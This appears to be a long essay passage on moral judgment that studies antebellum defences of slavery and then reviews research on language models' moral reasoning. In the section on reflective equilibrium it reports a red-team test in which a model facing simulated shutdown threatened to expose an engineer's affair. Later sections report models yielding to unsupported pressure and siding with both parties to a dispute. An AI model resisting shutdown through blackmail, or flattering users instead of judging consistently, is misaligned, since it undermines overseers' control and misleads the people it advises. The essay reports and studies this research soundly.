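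She will find it harder to decide what to put in its place. In the disease problem, she can see that both descriptions refer to the same outcomes, so she knows she should give the same answer to both. She still has to choose between the safe programme and the risky one. In the trolley problem, presentation order changed people's ratings of Switch by one point on the seven-point scale but their ratings of Push by only 0.3. This is a reason to be less confident about Switch than about Push, but the ratings of Push could be stable because they reflect a stubborn prejudice.

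Psychologists also cannot settle by experiment which influences are irrelevant. Participants in the 2015 study rated Push as worse (5.3) than Drop (4.5), although both acts use one person's death to save five. The main difference is that in Push someone pushes the victim by hand. A utilitarian may call this a bias and discard the stronger reaction to Push. A critic may say that laying hands on a person is a special kind of wrong, and that people were right to notice it. Both can cite the same experiment, and each will probably find it easier to see bias in judgments that count against their own theory.

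## Published defences of slavery as a test of several conditions at once

American slavery is a better test of moral judgment than the trolley problem, because hardly anyone now doubts that slavery was wrong, while people who disagree about the trolley problem also disagree about who judged well. Slavery's defenders also published long arguments in its favour. According to Christian Ethics Today's *Learning the Lessons of Slavery*, Southern preachers studied the Bible "with minute care" to settle the question, and defended slavery almost unanimously. We can therefore examine one of these defences to see how well its author argued and which conditions of idealized judgment he failed to meet.

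### Stringfellow's argument

Thornton Stringfellow, in *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841), wrote as the pastor of a Baptist church in Virginia. He starts with a definition that his opponents could accept. A slave is someone whom another person holds as property, without consent, and may sell, along with any children. He then makes four claims: that God approved of slavery in Abraham's time, that God wrote it into the law of Moses, that Jesus recognized it as lawful, and that it is "full of mercy". The first three belong to a single argument:

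1. Conduct is sinful only if the Bible condemns it, through a prohibition, a moral principle or the example of inspired people.
2. God favoured Abraham and other slaveholders and never rebuked them for holding slaves.
3. The law of Moses allowed the Israelites to buy foreigners as slaves and leave them to their children.
4. The same law tells people to love their neighbours as themselves, and God would not permit what his own principle forbids.
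5. Jesus neither prohibited slavery nor added any principle against it, and his apostles told slaves to obey their masters.
6. American slavery is the same relation as slavery in the Bible.
7. Therefore American slavery is not sinful.

Stringfellow's Baptist readers would have accepted the first premise, and he cites Bible verses to support the next four. If all the premises are true, the conclusion very nearly follows.

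He also sought objections. He sent the essay to a prominent abolitionist in New York, probably the Baptist preacher Elon Galusha, and promised to give up slavery if the Bible convinced him that it was sinful. He then published the passages Galusha cited, with his own replies. The table gives six of these passages, each with the point Galusha probably had in mind.

| Passage | Point against slavery | Stringfellow's reply |
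|---|---|---|
| God made all nations "of one blood" | Masters and slaves share one nature | So did the Israelites and the foreigners they enslaved |
| Do not return a runaway slave to his master | A person is not ordinary property | The law sheltered slaves who fled cruel foreign masters, and it assumes that slavery existed |
| Do to others as you would have them do to you | Nobody would choose to be a slave | Moses taught the same principle alongside slavery, so it governs how masters and slaves treat each other |
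| Rulers lord it over the Gentiles, but you must not | Christians should not dominate others | Jesus was warning leaders not to abuse their authority |
| Do not be called masters | Christians should not be masters | Jesus also said to call no man father, and that does not abolish parenthood |
| Whoever steals and sells a man must die | Slavery begins with theft | Slave states need such laws too, and Virginia has one |

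The reply about masters and fathers is good, and an abolitionist should have stopped citing that verse. The reply about theft is much weaker, because it doesn't address whether kidnappers had stolen the ancestors of Virginia's slaves. Still, few of the student essays or online debate posts that researchers have graded answer objections nearly as well as this essay does.

### What Stringfellow left out

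Stringfellow says that Jacob purchased his two wives, and that Abraham took the slave Hagar as a secondary wife. If God's favour towards these men shows that he approved of their slaveholding, it should also show that he approved of buying wives and having several at once, which Stringfellow did not want to prove. A Baptist pastor could reply that Christianity later withdrew the permission for polygamy, but then he could no longer treat God's favour towards Abraham as evidence about what God approves in general. Because Stringfellow never compares slaveholding with polygamy, a reader can miss the inconsistency.

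Stringfellow comes closer to contradicting himself when he discusses Job, who longs for the grave because there "the servant is free from his master". To prove that this servant was a slave, Stringfellow argues that usually only death could end sufferings like his. Some pages later he calls the same institution merciful. He can escape the contradiction by saying that masters were crueller in Job's time, but this makes it harder for him to use the slavery of that time as a model.

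His first premise, that only the Bible can show that something is sinful, is the most damaging because it means that nothing a slave could report about slavery would count against it. Under the requirement of total evidence, he should still have listened to slaves, at least before claiming that slavery is full of mercy.

He offers little support for that claim. He says, without giving figures, that slavery has saved more lives than there are people on earth, because it gave victors a reason to spare their captives, and that American slaves are better off than any equal number of labourers anywhere. In his reply to Galusha he adds that a neighbour left his slaves an estate worth $40,000 or $50,000, and that over 200 slaves nearby had inherited something from their masters. He does not weigh these cases against the more than 100,000 slaves who left Virginia in the 1830s, many because their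 owners had sold them. He also says that masters would educate their slaves if Northerners did not stir up sedition. But Spannaus, in an article on the Virginia debates, reports that the state's legislature had forbidden anyone to teach Black people to read and write.

Stringfellow quotes Moses, Paul and the historian Edward Gibbon, but no American slave. By 1841 he could have read the published narratives of Charles Ball and Moses Roper, who had both escaped slavery. In 1845, five years before a Washington press reissued Stringfellow's essay, Frederick Douglass described how his mother walked twelve miles at night, after a day in the fields, to lie beside him until he fell asleep. Douglass saw her only four or five times in his life. Such testimony could have given Stringfellow some of the acquaintance he lacked.

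He was not disinterested either, since he writes of "our slaves" and "our property", and this affects his reading of the Golden Rule. He asks how a master would want to be treated if he were a slave, and answers that he would want kindness and fair provision. But imagining himself in the slave's position also requires him to ask whether he would accept being a slave at all.

The evidence on myside bias is mixed. He sought out a capable opponent, published the man's case and admitted that his own "prejudices" might explain why it failed to convince him, which is more than most authors do. But he asked only for corrections to his reading of the Bible, and he concluded that every passage he received either supported him or had no bearing on the question.

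### Dew's statistics

Thomas Roderick Dew, a professor at the College of William & Mary, relied more on economics and statistics. In 1831 the preacher Nat Turner led a slave rebellion in Virginia in which at least 55 white and 120 Black people died. The state legislature then debated emancipation in public. *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia* quotes a newspaper's praise of the speeches as worthy of Rome or Athens. The legislature took no steps towards abolition, and Dew wrote a review of the debate that defended slavery.

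Mark, in *T. R. Dew's A Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature*, reprints a passage in which Dew argues that slaves are morally unfit for freedom. Using the state's penitentiary reports, Dew found one conviction a year for every 16,000 white people, one for every 22,000 slaves and one for every 5,000 free Black people. He inferred that free Black people committed crimes over four times as often as slaves.

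These figures have much the same flaw as the hospital columnist's survival rates. Masters punished most slaves' offences themselves, and courts usually had the slaves who came before them whipped, hanged or sold out of the state. Penitentiary reports would therefore have recorded few crimes by slaves, however many they committed. Dew may not have been hiding this, since any Virginian would have known it, but he drew his conclusion as if it made no difference.

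He also concedes that white people's prejudice would hold freed slaves down whatever the law said. He treats that prejudice as a fixed obstacle, and so as a reason to keep Black people enslaved. He doesn't consider that white people might have a duty to overcome it.

### Arguments on the other side

Galusha had the better conclusion, but his case, at least as Stringfellow reports it, is not clearly better argued. His main argument is sound. Slavery means holding a person as property, and if it is right to hold someone as property, it is right to treat him as property. Galusha thinks it can't be right to treat a person that way, so he concludes that slavery is wrong. The law on runaway slaves gives him some support, because it forbids people to return a neighbour's slave, while the preceding chapter of Deuteronomy orders them to return his stray ox.

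But Galusha's claim that this one law "forever sets the question at rest" is far too strong, because the law doesn't explain why Leviticus permits buying foreigners and bequeathing them. His other passages vary greatly in quality, and none of them describes what happened to slaves in America. New York had ended slavery in 1827, so he had little to lose by condemning it. This removed one source of partiality but didn't acquaint him with slavery. However, Stringfellow chose which parts of Galusha's argument to report, so the original may have been better.

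A fairer comparison is Angelina Grimké's *Appeal to the Christian Women of the South* (1836). Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in Charleston and saw slavery firsthand, though not as a slave. She sets out her case in seven numbered propositions, as orderly as Stringfellow's, and answers the usual biblical defences. One proposition is that nothing deserving the name of slavery ever existed under Jewish law. To support it, she cites the law's many protections for servants and the jubilee, when the Israelites were to proclaim liberty throughout the land. Her reading of Leviticus is strained, and Stringfellow seems to have the better argument on this point, but she knew far more than he did about slavery itself.

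Abolitionists outside the Bible debate also used arguments that could backfire. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (2024) examines writers who explained the supposed failings of enslaved people as effects of slavery. This explanation answered the claim that Africans were naturally inferior. But a reader who accepted that slavery had damaged people's characters had already accepted part of Dew's argument that they were not ready to be free.

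A reader who knew nothing about slavery could not reliably pick the right side by judging how well these texts are written. Grimké's advantage over Stringfellow comes from what she had seen.

### Complexity across the debate

In *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America* (1994), the psychologists Philip Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson compared political statements by prominent people across the full range of positions on slavery. They scored the statements for integrative complexity, which measures whether an author recognizes more than one legitimate side to a question and relates the sides to each other.

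Scores run from 1 to 7. "Slavery is theft and must end today" would score 1. "Slavery is wrong, but the Constitution protects it in the South" would score about 3, because it includes two considerations. An author who also explained how keeping slavery out of the western territories could weaken it without breaking up the Union might score 5, because he has connected the two considerations. Higher scores require a broader framework that relates several such trade-offs.

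The researchers compared four groups:

- Abolitionists wanted to end slavery.
- Free-soil Republicans opposed its spread but would tolerate it where it already existed.
- Buchanan Democrats would let it spread to some new territories in order to hold the Union together.
- Defenders thought slavery was right and should continue.

The two middle groups scored higher than either the abolitionists or the defenders. Tetlock had predicted this pattern from his value pluralism model, according to which people reason in complex ways when two values that matter about equally to them conflict. A free-soil Republican who hated slavery and valued the Union had to weigh one against the other. An abolitionist who thought no union was worth keeping if it meant accepting slavery had much less to weigh, and so did a planter who saw nothing wrong with slavery.

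On this evidence, a simple style does little to distinguish the people who were most right about slavery from those who were most wrong. A complex style often accompanied a compromise that left millions enslaved. The forecasters who considered conflicting points of view were somewhat more accurate than others. But a forecaster gains by taking seriously anything that might affect the outcome, while in a moral argument some considerations, such as a planter's wish to keep his workforce, deserve little weight.

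Complexity also differs from careful argument. Stringfellow answers one objection after another but grants his opponents almost nothing, so most of his passages would probably score low for complexity. And the researchers scored public statements, in which a politician who needed votes from both sides had reason to sound balanced whatever he thought in private.

### Anderson on how moral belief changed

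In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the history of abolition to examine how societies correct moral mistakes. She argues that the standard methods of moral philosophy did little to correct slaveholders' bias when white abolitionists used them. Appeals to abstract principles settled nothing, because both sides accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God but disagreed about what these required. Asking masters to imagine themselves as slaves failed for similar reasons. A master who believed that Black people could not manage freedom might conclude that in their place he would want a kind owner. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many white abolitionists shared their opponents' racism and deference to authority and scripture.

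Stringfellow's essay supports the first two of these claims well. On the third, a defender of reflective equilibrium can object that he never attempted the wide form, which would have made him examine rival principles and his beliefs about Black people. That is true, but nothing forced him to attempt it, and Anderson is asking which practices correct the judgments of powerful people as they actually are. Their power lets them mistake what suits them for what is right and silence the people who could correct them.

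She thinks correction came largely from contention, in which people publicly challenge a practice and make those in power respond. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how campaigners in Britain sent Parliament petitions from all over the country and organized a boycott of slave-grown sugar, while enslaved people resisted across the Atlantic. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Planters arguing among themselves could ask what they might do with their slaves, but rebels and former slaves on lecture platforms challenged them to justify slavery to the people they had enslaved.

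Participation by enslaved and formerly enslaved people also mattered because it was evidence against the claim that Black people could not reason. A formerly enslaved man who lectured to a full hall provided that evidence whatever he said in the lecture, while a white abolitionist giving the same speech did not.

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that societies can test moral principles by living under them, and that these experiments correct bias more reliably when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. Dew had predicted that freeing the slaves would bring immediate famine and yearly insurrections. Britain freed about 800,000 people in its colonies in the 1830s, and no such catastrophe followed. Sugar production did fall in Jamaica, and planters took this as proof that freedom had failed. Many freed people had left the plantations to grow food on their own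 land, which was a large part of why they wanted freedom. Anyone who heard only from the planters would have misread the result.

### The case for written argument

The same history contains good evidence that written arguments changed people's minds. Anderson herself opens *The Quest for Free Labor* with William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholding newspaper editor in South Carolina. An antislavery argument in Francis Wayland's moral philosophy textbook shook his confidence in slavery. Brisbane later freed his slaves, moved north and campaigned for abolition, against his own interests.

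In 1785 Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was right to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize and knew little about the subject. The reading he did for the essay horrified him. After winning, he decided that if the essay was true, somebody ought to end the slave trade, and he spent much of his life trying to do so. An author can therefore start writing an argument without any conviction and become convinced in the process.

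Published testimony reached far more people than any speaker could. Olaudah Equiano published an account of his enslavement in 1789, and it went through several editions within a few years. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, described the trade in a pamphlet of 1788. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which reports a lecture by Anderson, Newton felt no scruples while he worked in the trade and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement began to challenge it. His case fits both readings, because the movement seems to have prompted his change of mind and his pamphlet then gave the movement evidence.

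Much of the disagreement disappears because a petition is itself a piece of writing. The petitions of the 1790s added thousands of signatures to the pamphlets' case, along with a demand that Parliament had to deal with. Argument seems to have worked best on readers who owned no slaves, who then put pressure on those who did. It failed in Virginia, where white men debated eloquently for two weeks and then tightened the laws against Black people. In the South as a whole, slavery ended only after a civil war. How much the pamphlets contributed remains an open question. Even if they contributed a great deal, that would show that good arguments and testimony can change readers, not that an author who argues well has judged well.

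### What one case can show

Stringfellow's essay is a counterexample to any claim that careful argument guarantees sound moral judgment. It doesn't show how often one occurs without the other, which we could estimate only by comparing the rates of careful writing on both sides of the slavery debate. Nobody seems to have measured these rates, and grading the texts fairly would be difficult because graders could see on nearly every page which side a text takes.

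Hindsight makes the arguments even harder to grade. Virginians of the time regarded Dew as an expert who deserved the greatest confidence, but Mark calls his arguments "so patently absurd today" that it is hard to believe anyone took them seriously. A reader who already knows that slavery was wrong will search Dew's statistics until she finds the flaw. She would probably not search Grimké's reading of Leviticus as hard, so the faults she finds depend partly on where she looked.

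Anderson faces the same difficulty at a larger scale. In a lecture on *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she asks how people can know that abolition was a case of moral learning without assuming that their present beliefs are correct. She answers by studying how people changed their minds and what lessons they drew from emancipation. A change that follows new testimony and failed predictions looks more like learning than one that follows a purge of dissenters. This helps, but a committed defender of slavery could still dispute which lessons were right.

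Her account also rests on closely connected events, because the movements in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States influenced one another. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, argues that people in many civilizations questioned slavery but that a lasting and successful campaign against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the start of that campaign to circumstances that the American Revolution created. The arguments were much older. Four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had cited the Golden Rule against slavery in 1688, and the century of delay suggests that good arguments were not enough by themselves. With only one campaign to study, though, historians cannot check whether a different mixture of argument and pressure would have worked sooner.

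Slavery is also an unusual example because its defenders had so much to lose. Slaves were the most valuable property in the South after land, and by some estimates were worth more than land. Authors rarely have so strong a motive to reach one answer to a moral question, and the people who know most about the question are rarely excluded so completely. On a question such as whether to keep a promise to a dying friend, an author's interests may hardly matter, so the quality of her argument could be a better guide to her judgment than it was in Virginia in 1841.

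## What language models learn from careful moral writing

Stringfellow's defence of slavery and Grimké's attack on it are both out of copyright and free to read online, so a language model could easily learn from both. Neither text has a label showing which author was right. A model trained on such writing might learn to judge well, or only to write as these authors did.

### How texts become answers

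During pretraining, a program hides the next word of a text, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model's numerical settings to make the actual word slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. A model can better predict what follows "the farmers will object that" in an essay on flooding if it has learned what farmers usually object to and how essayists usually reply. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text asks whether the city may flood the farms, the model might produce an argument, an angry letter or more exam questions.

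To turn a base model into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of good answers, then have people rank several of its answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model does much of the assessing, guided by a written list of principles called a constitution.

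According to Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, a text's influence on a language model depends on how often it is repeated, how predictable its language is, its quality, when it appears in training, and later training. He does not measure these effects, but an invented example shows how large they could be. Suppose a collection contains 300 texts on flooding by farmers and 700 by columnists. A filter that favours polished prose keeps 20% of the farmers' texts and 60% of the columnists', leaving 60 and 420, so the farmers' share falls from 30% to 12.5%. If other websites have reprinted each surviving column three times and the developers miss the duplicates, the farmers' share falls to about 3%.

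Feedback can then have the opposite effect. If the people who rank answers prefer those that mention the farmers' losses, the finished model may bring them up constantly, even though it learned about them from very few texts. So it isn't possible to determine a model's moral views by counting the essays it learned from.

### Neuman's view from everywhere

Neuman nevertheless thinks that a model may come closer to impartiality than any of the authors it learned from. A rich man who tries to reason behind Rawls's veil of ignorance has still lived as a rich man. A model has no class, family or childhood, and it has learned from the arguments of both landlords and tenants without being either. Rawls pursued impartiality by removing identities, whereas a model might approach it by combining many of them. Neuman calls the result a "view from everywhere".

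He presents this as a hypothesis because an answer can sound impartial for other reasons. The table lists his four mechanisms and a result that would support each.

| Mechanism | How it produces an impartial-sounding answer | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Rawlsian reasoning | The model protects basic liberties and whoever is worst off | The verdict stays the same when groups exchange names |
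| Averaging | The model compromises among the positions in its training texts | Verdicts follow the balance of opinion in those texts |
| Dominant discourse | The model repeats the norms of educated, English-language institutions | Verdicts match those norms where other traditions disagree |
| Later training | Developers reward language about safety, fairness and inclusion | Such language is much rarer in the base model |

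A model that recommends taxing the rich to pay for clinics could be doing any of these things, and its prose might be the same in every case. Neuman therefore proposes testing models on imaginary societies whose groups have unfamiliar names, such as Orins and Belans. If the Orins are poor and ill, a model should give them the same protection as a familiar group in the same position. Researchers could also describe a society in which a historically dominant group has become the poorest, and see whether the model protects that group or the groups that texts usually describe as worst off.

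Another of his tests separates Rawls's reasoning from that of the economist John Harsanyi, who gave each chooser an equal chance of being anybody. Suppose one policy gives 90 people a welfare of 50 and ten people a welfare of 10, while another gives all 100 people 40. Harsanyi's chooser expects 46 under the first policy and 40 under the second, and so takes the first. A chooser who gives priority to the worst off takes the second, because nobody falls below 40. A model that has only learned to call its recommendation fair may not respond to this difference.

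Neuman reports no results from these tests in his draft, so his proposal is still a research programme. He also acknowledges that training texts often describe poor and marginalized people from the outside, and that a model combining a thousand such descriptions still reflects only the outsiders' view. Adding these people's own testimony would help, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give it, and Neuman sees no neutral way to decide. Combining many standpoints can also produce contradictions, as Betz and Richardson found with their simulated authors.

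Language models may not remain disinterested. Neuman points out that a model with lasting goals and a role in an organization could become another interested party. If a company has a model manage its budget and judges it by how much it saves, its advice on whether staff deserve a pay rise would be about as biased as a finance director's.

### Does training resemble reflective equilibrium?

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that developers who train models in stages have unintentionally arrived at something like the method of Rawls and Daniels.

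| Part of the method | Brophy's counterpart in training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgments | Pretraining data | Many texts do not state anyone's judgment |
| Considered judgments | Example answers and human rankings | Raters may not meet Rawls's conditions |
| Moral principles | The constitution, and regular patterns in the model's behaviour | Nobody has to endorse a pattern of behaviour |
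| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, but also the constitution and other instructions | The constitution has no independent support |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of feedback | The principles usually stay fixed |

Brophy compares pretraining data to the raw intuitions a person has before setting aside those she formed in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. He does not claim that the data are considered judgments. If they belong in the process at all, they belong at this early stage, because they include jokes, advertisements, villains' speeches and debate exercises, and even a sincere essay may defend a conclusion that its author only leans towards. Some careful essays express considered judgments, but pretraining handles them the same way as everything else.

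On his account, the selection happens later, when people write example answers and rank the model's replies. Whether their rankings count as considered judgments depends on the raters. Someone who compares two answers about euthanasia may be calm and have nothing to gain, which meets two of Rawls's conditions. But she may know little about euthanasia and have only a minute to decide. She is also judging the answers rather than euthanasia itself, so she may prefer one because it is clear, polite or suitably cautious.

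Feedback corresponds even less well to reflective revision. Suppose a constitution tells a model to be honest, and a rater prefers an answer that recommends lying to protect a refugee. A person seeking reflective equilibrium would notice the conflict and revise either the judgment or the principle. Training only makes answers like the preferred one more probable. It leaves the principle unchanged and doesn't require anyone to reconcile it with the judgment. Brophy recognizes this problem, criticizes constitutions for being static, and proposes that repeated conflicts should trigger a review of the principles under human supervision.

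Another problem is that he lists the constitution among both the principles and the background theories. This violates Daniels's independence constraint, since a constitution can't provide an independent check on itself.

Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is a better match because it resembles the search for counterexamples. Brophy's example is a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing a simulated shutdown, sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. The test exposed a conflict between the model's behaviour and its developers' principles, much as a thought experiment can expose a conflict between someone's judgment and her theory. But the developers then had to decide what to change. Brophy accepts that designers do the reflecting and that they mainly want safe behaviour, whereas reflective equilibrium aims at justified beliefs. His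 comparison could help developers deliberate better about principles, but it gives no reason to think that a model has done the deliberating for them.

### Stability when the wording changes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides a useful test of how closely GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B meet a condition like Firth's consistency. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each model had to decide whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or say that it could not give a verdict.

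The researchers then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. The researchers also varied how they asked for a verdict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (cases without three identical verdicts in three attempts) | 8.3% |
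| A trivial edit, such as a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A retelling in a different narrative voice | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| The same instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Trivial edits affected the models' verdicts no more than chance variation did, while a change of narrator had a much larger effect. Some of that sensitivity may be reasonable, because people who tell their own story have a motive to flatter themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also concede that a retelling can subtly alter what readers infer about someone's intentions. A change of verdict is harder to justify when the only difference is where the instructions appear.

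The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others because they come from 100 unaltered posts, chosen so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. This gave extra weight to cases in which both parties or neither seemed to be at fault, and verdicts on those cases changed most easily. The final row also relies on a model to sort free-form advice into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.

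One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault in the original post. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic" in its explanation, though he had done the same thing in both versions. A reader who saw only one version's explanation might have found it satisfactory.

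Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not clearly more stable. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall in a sample of 1,200 cases. In the three whose reasoning was visible, the researchers looked for passages where the model checked its conclusion or reconsidered an alternative. When such passages appeared under all three ways of asking, verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when there were none. A reader who took the checking as a sign of a settled judgment would usually have been wrong, though the checking probably did not cause the disagreement, since hard cases tend to produce both.

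Human judgment is unstable too, as the philosophers' answers to the trolley problem showed. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Responses to context and pressure

A good judge should change her verdict when a relevant fact changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone can prevent harm only by breaking a moral rule. For example, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers varied 302 such dilemmas in up to three ways. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family".

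All three changes made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, close relationships had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3).

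The results suggest that a model can give the usual verdict on a standard dilemma without responding to its features as people do. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, while a small model called OpenHermes agreed on only 35%. But when the researchers described suffering vividly, OpenHermes's shifts followed the human pattern more closely, with a correlation of .61 compared with .50 for GPT-4o mini. These figures are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas.

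The effect of "your family" is relevant to Neuman's hypothesis. Models have no families, but many still gave extra weight to an imaginary one. This need not be a mistake, since many philosophers think people are allowed to favour their relatives, and the model had to answer as someone with a family. But it does show that other people's attachments can influence a model's verdict even though the model has none of its own.

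In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers, and told the models which answer experts or most respondents supposedly preferred. They gave no reasons for the preference, so it should not have mattered much. The table shows the average results under the strongest pressure, counting an answer as correct if it matches the benchmark's label.

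| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Gave up a correct answer under misleading pressure | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Gave up a wrong answer under helpful pressure | 40.2% | 36.8% |

On factual questions, the models were more likely to follow the pressure when it pointed to the correct answer. On moral questions, the direction made almost no difference, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. But the first row suggests a simpler explanation. With two options, helpful and misleading pressure both push the model to switch to the other answer. If its original answers match the benchmark no better than chance, which of them count as correct is almost random, so we should expect the model to abandon correct and incorrect answers about equally often.

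The chance-level score is surprising because Sauter and Schirmer report that models in earlier studies matched human preferences in clear-cut cases. The new question format may have confused these nine models. It is clearer that some models readily abandoned moral answers because of an unsupported claim about experts or majorities. The rate varied greatly between models. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o gave up 13% of its correct moral answers, while GPT-4o mini gave up 68%.

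The models did worse when asked to reason briefly before answering, giving up 50.7% of their correct moral answers under misleading pressure. The researchers used a model to classify 500 samples of reasoning from cases where a model had given in. In about 82% of the moral cases, the pressure had shaped the argument itself. One model argued that people commonly accept staying up late to help a boss, and inferred that it was morally acceptable. This reasoning addresses the question, but its conclusion came from the note about what other people had chosen. In about 35% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right conclusion and only the final answer followed the pressure, so a reader could have spotted the mismatch.

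### Coherence without impartiality

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single scale of value could explain their choices. Such a scale fitted the choices of larger models better, which means their preferences were more coherent. But some of the values were far from impartial. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

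If these figures describe real preferences, the models are milder versions of the coherent Caligula. Critics object that the questions forced the models to choose. Someone who values two lives equally can't say so if she has to pick one, and a slight preference for certain words could then look like a preference for certain people. The inferred exchange rates also don't show what a model would recommend if a hospital asked it how to allocate beds. The result still shows that the two conditions are distinct, because the larger models' greater coherence did not guarantee that they valued people equally.

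A more practical test of impartiality is to have both parties to a quarrel ask a model for advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models given opposing accounts of the same Reddit conflict sided with both narrators in nearly half the cases. If a sister and brother disagree about who should look after their mother, each could receive a considerate, well-argued reply in their favor, and a reader would need to see both replies to notice the problem.

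### Distance from the public

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models with a nationally representative sample of Americans who had rated 116 short scenarios in an earlier survey. The scenarios cover six kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Each model rated how wrong the behaviour in each scenario was, from 0 to 4.

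The models ranked the scenarios in roughly the same order as the public. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the public did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The difference was largest for loyalty. For almost every developer, the ratings of larger and more capable models differed more from the public's than those of smaller or older models.

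A model's distance from public opinion does not show whether it is mistaken or insightful. A model that matched the average white voter in Virginia in 1841 would have endorsed slavery, and an ideal observer would presumably disagree with every existing public about something. The models' low ratings for disloyalty might reflect a more universal outlook, or only the opinions of the people who write most of the text and design the later training. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward directly. He also cautions that he compared the models with only one human sample.

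Models from different companies often sound alike on moral questions. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave eight models five classic dilemmas and questioned them about their principles. The models generally emphasized preventing harm, fairness and attention to context, although they differed in how readily they chose and how much weight they gave to rules. This agreement should count for less than agreement among eight independent judges. Neuman and colleagues expect the companies' training texts to overlap substantially, and companies that want a cautious, inoffensive assistant may reward similar answers.

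### What readers' ratings measure

In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than replies from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*.

The ratings show that the advice met ordinary readers' expectations of good advice, but not that it was correct, because nobody had an independent list of right answers to compare it with. Readers also judged each reply by itself, so they could not see whether the model would have advised the other party differently, changed its verdict when the story was retold, or deferred to a claim about what experts think. People in the persuasion experiments were also poor at noticing false claims. Some tests ask whether people can distinguish a model's moral judgments from a human's, and Brophy similarly objects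 that these tests ignore the process behind the answers.

One remedy is to assess a model's reasons separately from its verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Daniel Kilov and colleagues (2025) divide moral competence into five abilities: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, linking them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognizing when more information is needed. They compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard scenarios, which point out the relevant features, the models generally did better than ordinary people. When the researchers hid those features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse.

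By the time an author comparing two hospitals has written "the ambulances take most of the severe cases to South", she has done the hard part of noticing that this fact matters. Her essay includes the fact and the argument built on it, but not the many other facts about the hospitals that she considered and left out. A model trained on moral essays like hers may therefore learn how to argue from the right facts without learning how to find them.

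### Is the writing or the later training responsible?

Most of these results come from finished models, so they can't show whether a model learned something from moral writing or developers added it afterwards. Kirgis found that models from the same company tend to resemble one another. He considers this consistent with an effect of later training, but says he cannot identify the cause from his study. Neuman and colleagues think a model's caution and politeness probably come from later training, and its familiarity with philosophical ideas from pretraining. They admit this is an inference, because outsiders cannot separate the training stages in commercial systems.

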